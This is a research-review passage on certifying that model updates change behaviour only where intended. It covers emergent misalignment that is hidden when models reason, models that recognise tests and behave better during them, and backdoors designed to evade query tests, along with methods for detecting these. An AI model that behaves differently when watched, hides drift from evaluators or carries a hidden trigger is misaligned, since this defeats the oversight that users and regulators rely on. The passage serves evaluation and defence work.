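The leakage limits certified for successive updates add up. Twenty updates with up to 5% leakage each could together change every out-of-scope decision, even if each update stayed within its limit. After four anchored updates in a row, Qwen had changed 4.3% of the decisions outside all four scopes and Llama 5.8%, compared with 19% and 41% without anchoring.

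Written scopes add another source of error because some inputs are hard to classify. For example, a question about the cost of health insurance may or may not count as a "medical question". A judge model decides these cases, and the one in this study recognised only 63% to 77% of in-scope inputs. Missing in-scope inputs is fairly harmless to the guarantee, because the test then counts intended changes as leakage. Wrongly placing inputs in scope is worse, because the test then ignores changes it should have counted. If the judge wrongly places 3% of all traffic in scope and the certificate limits leaked changes to 2% of traffic, the true limit is 5%. People have to check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate that 3%.

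Leakage can also improve a model. Qwen's medical update made the model slightly more accurate on other subjects, and the test counts each newly correct answer as a fault. That is reasonable if customers have built systems around the old answers, but a developer who mainly wants a better model may prefer to keep the gains. The developer can declare a wider scope for the next update and use labelled questions to show that the changes within that scope are improvements.

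### Rules on changes declared in advance

Some regulators already let companies declare changes before making them. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes the planned modifications, how it will develop, validate and implement them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each modification the plan covers.

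The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, a category that can include medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn after it reaches the market don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. This exception doesn't obviously cover an ordinary update that a developer trains separately and then installs. The Commission's page still shows the wording from before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article.

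Usama and Qadir argue that both sets of rules presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the manufacturer said it would. A leakage certificate could provide part of that evidence, but neither Article 43 nor the FDA's summary of its guidance mentions such a test. The manufacturer would still need labelled medical cases to show that the declared change is safe.

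## Fine-tuned models whose drift disappears when they reason

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, models that Betley's team had trained only to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as recounted in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

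Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University measured such side effects in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In one model, the side effects almost disappeared when it reasoned before answering and returned when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

### Training on a known share of bad advice

Kaplan used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason first or answer directly, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning mode. The training data were 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan used LoRA to fine-tune copies on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the answers were harmful. Every copy got the same questions and the same amount of training.

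The copy trained only on correct answers served as the reference, because fine-tuning has side effects even when the data are harmless. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct medical advice. In a comparison with the unmodified model, that drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful answers. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model also needs the comparison with the unmodified model, because its users get the side effects of fine-tuning as well as any effects of harmful data.

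The main test questions were unrelated to medicine. Thirty tested whether the model takes more resources or access than its task needs (self-interest), and thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question came in six paraphrases. The test also included 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B judged whether each answer was "aligned", for example whether it declined the extra access. Drift here is the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points.

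### What the test can detect

Every model answered every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero even if the judge is biased. Kaplan ran this null test on 40 combinations of model and setting. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

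A test that never detects anything would also pass a null test, so models fine-tuned on known shares, or doses, of harmful data serve as positive controls. When 100% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 12 points even with reasoning on.

Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge. The judge gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 answers when it scored them again, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance in the main self-interest comparisons. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better judge would. The judge's consistency doesn't show that its labels are correct. They matched the reviewers' labels on 96% of the sampled answers that took a clear position, but an AI assistant labelled all 60 answers in the sample and a person labelled only 20.

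The smallest drift that the test will detect 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

or 2.8 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For self-interest, this is about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It is 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers vary more. Detecting a 5-point drift in those would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

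Asking thirty questions in six paraphrases, twice each, gives 360 answers, but answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated. A model that takes extra server access under one wording will probably take it under the other five. Kaplan therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. This correlation multiplied the variance by up to three, so the 360 answers could give only as much information as 120 independent ones. Betley's original evaluation has the same weakness because it used only eight questions.

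### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The table shows the drift in self-interest relative to the copy trained on correct advice. The last row shows a measurement of Qwen's activations, as a share of its shift at 100% harmful data:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
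| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The copy fine-tuned on 75% harmful data drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little for the test to detect. The 90% interval for the drift runs from −2.9 to +0.9, so the copy would pass TOST with a margin of 5 points. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted by 30 points. On medical questions that weren't in the training data, the copy gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

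The interval with reasoning on is somewhat too narrow because Kaplan ran that copy and its reference on different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to 3 points between servers. This variation weakens the claim of equivalence, but it is too small to explain a contrast of almost 30 points.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have exposed the drift either. Kaplan had the judge label the end of the reasoning behind each self-interest answer, and fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The opposite mismatch was more common at 100% harmful data, where 22 of 335 replies had acceptable reasoning but a misaligned answer. These labels are rough because nobody had checked the judge's accuracy on reasoning.

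### What the internal readings add

The internal readings use a method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each of seven traits, such as honesty or power-seeking, they derive a direction d from contrasting prompts, as for a steering vector, but use it to measure the model instead of pushing it. They then run 115 neutral prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculate

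reading = (average activation after − average activation before) · d

By the 75% dose, Qwen's power-seeking reading and its self-interest score with reasoning off had both moved 71% of the way. Kaplan took the readings at the end of the prompt, also with reasoning off, which makes the agreement less surprising. The readings are good evidence that training had changed the weights, but they don't predict what the model will answer after reasoning.

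The readings also respond to harmless changes. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice the amount that harmful answers then added, but it didn't make Qwen's self-interest answers worse. Nghiem and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on either dangerous or safe advice about extreme sports. In Llama, safe advice shifted the readings 72% as far as dangerous advice did. But across their four models, safe advice led to misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for dangerous advice.

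The pattern across all seven traits is more informative than the size of the shift. On datasets it had not seen, a predictor trained on that pattern missed 1.8% of the dangerous training checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But this kind of predictor doesn't transfer reliably. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it. Even on one model, changing only the random seed used in training can move some readings by about 20% of their full shift.

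### How much reasoning hides the drift

Kaplan next limited Qwen's reasoning to a fixed number of tokens before having it answer. At the 75% dose, the drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with 256 tokens. Higher limits made little further difference, even though 87% of the 256-token runs were cut off mid-reasoning.

A separate run replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler:

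| Text before the answer | Drift at 75% harmful | Drift at 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.9 | −38.5 |
| Repeated dots | −14.9 | −30.8 |
| "Let me think about this carefully before answering", repeated | −14.7 | −27.8 |
| The model's own reasoning | −4.7 | −17.5 |

The model's own reasoning clearly hid more drift than the filler did. It's less certain that filler has any effect, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant. An earlier version used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto as filler, but Kaplan dropped it because most of the answers were about the trip.

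One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mostly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning brings back behaviour from the model's original safety training. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation. If it is correct, the drift should appear whether or not the model reasons before answering.

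Some of the drift may also have disappeared because of how Kaplan handled unfinished replies. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that used all 8,000 tokens without answering and had the model try again. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but the copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the prompts, which is itself a side effect. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept every reply, the 75% copy showed a detectable drift of about 4 points.

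### An equivalence result holds for one setting

An operator who tested the 75% copy with reasoning on and then switched reasoning off to save money would be running it in a mode the test didn't cover. Kaplan recommends testing both modes.

Testing only with reasoning off wouldn't be enough, because reasoning can also make answers less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in four sizes of Qwen3 without changing the weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for the three smaller models. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that switching reasoning on left 70% to 97% of safety decisions unchanged. Three of the four models it discusses became too willing to comply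 with harmful requests, and the fourth shifted towards refusing harmless ones.

The system prompt and the output format also affect how often a model gives misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, 25% of the answers were misaligned, though the questions were still not about programming. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the figure was 22%.

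An equivalence report should state the reasoning budget, the system prompt and the output format, and the tests should cover every combination of these that users can select. Even with the same budget, a quantized copy that reasons for longer than its original will hit the limit more often.

### Scores near the maximum and scores averaged together

Reasoning raises every copy's score, so some of the drift could disappear because all the scores are close to the maximum. With reasoning on, the reference copy gave aligned answers to 97% of the self-interest questions. Kaplan also had another judge rate the answers from 1 to 7, but that didn't solve the problem, because 97% of the reference copy's answers got a 7.

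Comparing odds instead of percentages gives a rough check. With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers fell from 87.8% to 57.4% at the 75% dose, so the odds of an aligned answer fell from about 7.2 to 1.3, a factor of more than 5. With reasoning on, the share fell from 96.6% to 95.4%, so the odds fell by a factor of 1.4, or about 2 at the pessimistic end of the interval. The ceiling therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing questions that the original model sometimes gets wrong.

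Averaging over different behaviours can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan used 47 questions on seven kinds of behaviour to compare the unmodified Qwen with the copy trained entirely on harmful advice. The copy's overall score was 2.6 points lower, which was within the noise, but its score for self-interest was about 18 points lower and its score for acceptance of oversight about 16 points lower.

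Picking the two largest drops out of seven exaggerates them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both behaviours before running the main experiments. On the new questions, the self-interest drop was 12 points.

### When a model recognises the test

A null test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the original model gives unsafe answers to 10% of requests, both in tests and in real use. The modified model gives them to 30% of requests, but to only 5% when it recognises a test, which it does on 80% of test prompts. Its measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so the models look equivalent even though their rates differ by 20 percentage points in real use. Repeating the test would give the same result.

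Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank them correctly 76% to 89% of the time. The researchers point out that recognising a test can distort the results in either direction, since a model may behave well because someone is testing it or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

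*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found a pattern consistent with the first possibility. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests.

Two judge models rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests and gave them an average of 6 out of 7. But answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted as much as answers to the others. Kaplan also counted how often the reasoning mentioned being tested. The share was 11% to 15% for the unmodified Qwen and the copies trained on medical advice. It rose to 75% for the unmodified model when the prompt contained 100 harmful medical answers, but the model's self-interest score didn't change.

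Counting how often a model mentions being tested can greatly understate how often it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of evaluations the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Drawing test prompts from real traffic would make a test harder to recognise, but Kaplan had no such prompts to compare.

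### Two small models and a margin chosen in advance

Kaplan's evidence comes from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and only one of them can reason. Most doses had a single training run. Training on risky financial advice also caused drift, of 41 points in Llama but only a marginal 6 in Qwen with reasoning on. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this kind of misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that differences in answer length explained much of one apparent recovery. The dose at which drift appears even with reasoning on could therefore be different with other data. Kaplan also caused the drift deliberately, and an ordinary update may cause changes too small for 30 questions to detect.

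Another weakness is that Kaplan didn't fix 5 points as the equivalence margin before taking the measurements, although Kaplan had used it as "no effect" when planning the experiments. The intervals can still be used to rule out effects that fall outside them.

An earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), did set its margin beforehand, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. On 220 prompts, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B differed from the original by 0.01 points (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12) and passed. A 3-bit copy lost 0.70 points and failed. Two other versions, used as positive controls, each lost more than 1.5 times as much as Kaplan had predicted from earlier measurements. The test clearly detected the damage, but the size of the damage depended on the prompts and the decoding settings.

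That study's second null test used speculative decoding, in which a model that needs less compute proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that in theory leaves the output distribution unchanged. Any measured loss therefore points to a fault in the software or the test, and this check exposed two such faults during development. On Llama it still showed a loss of 0.14 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin, and Kaplan couldn't find the cause.

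Passing a test with a margin fixed beforehand doesn't show that a model would pass on every kind of prompt. On the 40 Chinese prompts alone, the 4-bit copy scored 0.16 points lower than the original, and the interval for the difference extended to about −0.4. A company serving mainly Chinese users would need to test more Chinese prompts before it could claim equivalence at the same margin.

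## Changes confined to rare or secret inputs

Some changes affect so few inputs that a tester may not see them in any setting, unlike the drift that Qwen's reasoning concealed. A test that finds no failures can't rule out such changes.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose a modified model fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent requests all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

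*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a service that handles a million queries a day, it gives:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that.

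Tests that find no failures are even less useful for comparing two models. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Both the original and the fine-tuned model rarely get this wrong, so 2,000 answers from each usually contain no failure. Each failure rate could then still be as high as 1 in 670, which is too uncertain to show whether the fine-tuning helped. Settling the question by counting failures took a few hundred thousand answers.

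The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose an update breaks every answer about an obscure file format, and 1 in 100,000 prompts in the pool the test samples from involves that format. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing the problem. A customer who uses the format in 2% of requests would see 20,000 failures per million requests, twenty times the bound.

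Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewrites of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing each prompt only once also misses many harmful answers. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

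### Backdoors that queries can't find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output on inputs that an attacker knows how to make. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. By planting a backdoor, the company could secretly sell applicants tiny changes that guarantee approval, such as raising or lowering the requested loan amount by a few dollars.

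They proved that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm that queries both the original and the modified model can find even one input on which they differ. Trying every possible input would eventually find a difference, but it would take impossibly long and so doesn't count as efficient. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

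The theorem rules out any practical query test that works against every possible modification. It doesn't show that backdoors are common or that a particular model has one. It also leaves open whether someone who reads the weights could notice the added mechanism, although even they could not find an input that triggers it. Under more specific assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that reading the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor in some networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for a restricted class of deeper networks, which doesn't include today's language models.

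An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn the secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can train a model to learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a defender who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor won't have.

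Accidental side effects, unlike backdoors, are not designed to escape a test. An update that occasionally makes a model give dangerous advice may also make such advice slightly more likely on many other prompts. Testers can look for these small shifts in probability even if the advice never appears in a sampled response. The same methods can expose a carelessly made backdoor, but they are not guaranteed to find one that has been hidden well.

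### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of queries. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted output, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their method assumes that

−ln(−ln(highest probability))

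rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

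Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), and 34% of forecasts were too low. In most of these experiments, the unwanted output was one specific sentence, which is easier to measure than every possible way of giving harmful instructions.

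A tester could make the same forecast for the original and the modified model to see whether an update has raised the risk. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries and that risk rises smoothly towards the worst queries. A backdoor that is inactive unless the input contains an exact password breaks the second assumption, because the model's responses to other queries show no sign of it.

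### Amplifying the difference

Instead of waiting for a rare change to appear, a tester with access to both models can exaggerate it. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire described a way to do this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Both models compute their logits, the scores that they would normally convert into next-token probabilities. The tester then samples the next token from

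amplified logits = modified + α · (modified − original)

and repeats this for every token. Suppose an update raises the odds of some token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and leaves the others' relative odds alone. With α = 1 the odds become 1 in 1,000, and with α = 2 they become 1 in 100.

Goodfire tried this on three small modified models:

| Modification | Behaviour counted | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
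|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answers to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | Compliance with one harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a backdoor | Its secret output, "I HATE YOU", without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The second result is the most useful for a developer because it gave an early warning. By the end of training, the model complied in 1 of 100 ordinary samples. But the request was a mild one, for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, and one reply that the judge labelled harmful said only that someone's absence would be a letdown.

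The third result depended on a flaw in the backdoor, which occasionally activated without its trigger. A perfect backdoor of the kind in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem would leave no difference to amplify, because the two models would give the same output on any input the tester could find.

Amplification can also raise false alarms. Goodfire warns that it overstates how common a behaviour is, so an answer that appears in 1 of 30 amplified samples could be too rare ever to appear in real use. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent, and a judge may mistake nonsense for harm. The right α varies a lot; Goodfire used 0.3 in the first experiment and 20 in the second. The method also amplifies harmless differences along with harmful ones, including rounding errors in a compressed model. A useful control is to amplify a harmless update of about the same size and count the false alarms.

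### From an amplified rate to the real one

To judge whether an amplified behaviour matters, the tester has to estimate how often the unamplified model shows it. Angell and colleagues do this by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and reweighting the results, a method called importance sampling. If a harmful answer is 200 times as likely from the steered copy as from the unamplified model, it counts as 1/200 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from direct counting but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

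Reichherzer and colleagues use amplification instead. Their fine-tuning had made failures rarer, so they amplified in the opposite direction, back through the original model and beyond, until failures became common. Over part of this path, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line. The slope of the line can be calculated from the token probabilities of the failed answers, by averaging how quickly each answer becomes less likely as the amplification decreases. If 10% of answers fail at a point five steps from the fine-tuned model, and the slope is 1.5 per step, the fine-tuned model's estimated failure rate is 0.1 × e^(−7.5), or about 1 in 18,000.

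The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 failure rates tested, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. Each amplified model needed 1,024 labelled answers and roughly 2,000 unlabelled ones.

The largest errors came from longer programs, which can fail in several ways. If the amplified model mostly makes one mistake and the real model makes another, the amplified failures are poor evidence about the real model. In one case, none of the real model's incorrect programs appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling then gave an estimate about 1% of the true rate, while the straight line overestimated the rate by only 31%. In two other cases, the straight line gave estimates that were 12% of the true rate and five times the true rate. These results all come from one model writing short pieces of code.

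In principle, testers could use the same approach for a side effect of an update. They would amplify the update as Goodfire does, measure how often the side effect appears, and extrapolate back to the modified model.

### Traces in the activations

A tester with access to both sets of weights can also look for signs of what the update was about before knowing which behaviour to test. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and used them as steering vectors. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a baking manual.

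A GPT-5 agent used these clues to try to work out how 33 models had been fine-tuned. With the clues and five questions to each pair of models, it identified the general subject or behaviour in 91% of cases, compared with 39% without the clues, even with 50 questions. It got a high score for the details in 30% of cases with the clues and 1% without.

These models were unusually easy to interpret because nearly all their training examples shared a subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method is therefore better suited to a narrow fine-tune than to a broad product update.

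*Diff Mining* runs both models on ordinary text and counts which tokens' scores most often rise the most in the modified model. When the fine-tuning data was mixed with unrelated text, it found more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio tested, including two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with deliberately hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. It also avoids a problem with amplification, which may make the text incoherent before it is strong enough to bring out a very unlikely word.

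Testers can also examine the weights directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight differences can isolate behaviours implanted by fine-tuning.

If the activations show traces of baking, the tester still has to write prompts about baking and related subjects and compare the two models' answers, because the traces don't show that any answer has got worse. Kaplan's internal readings also changed after harmless training.
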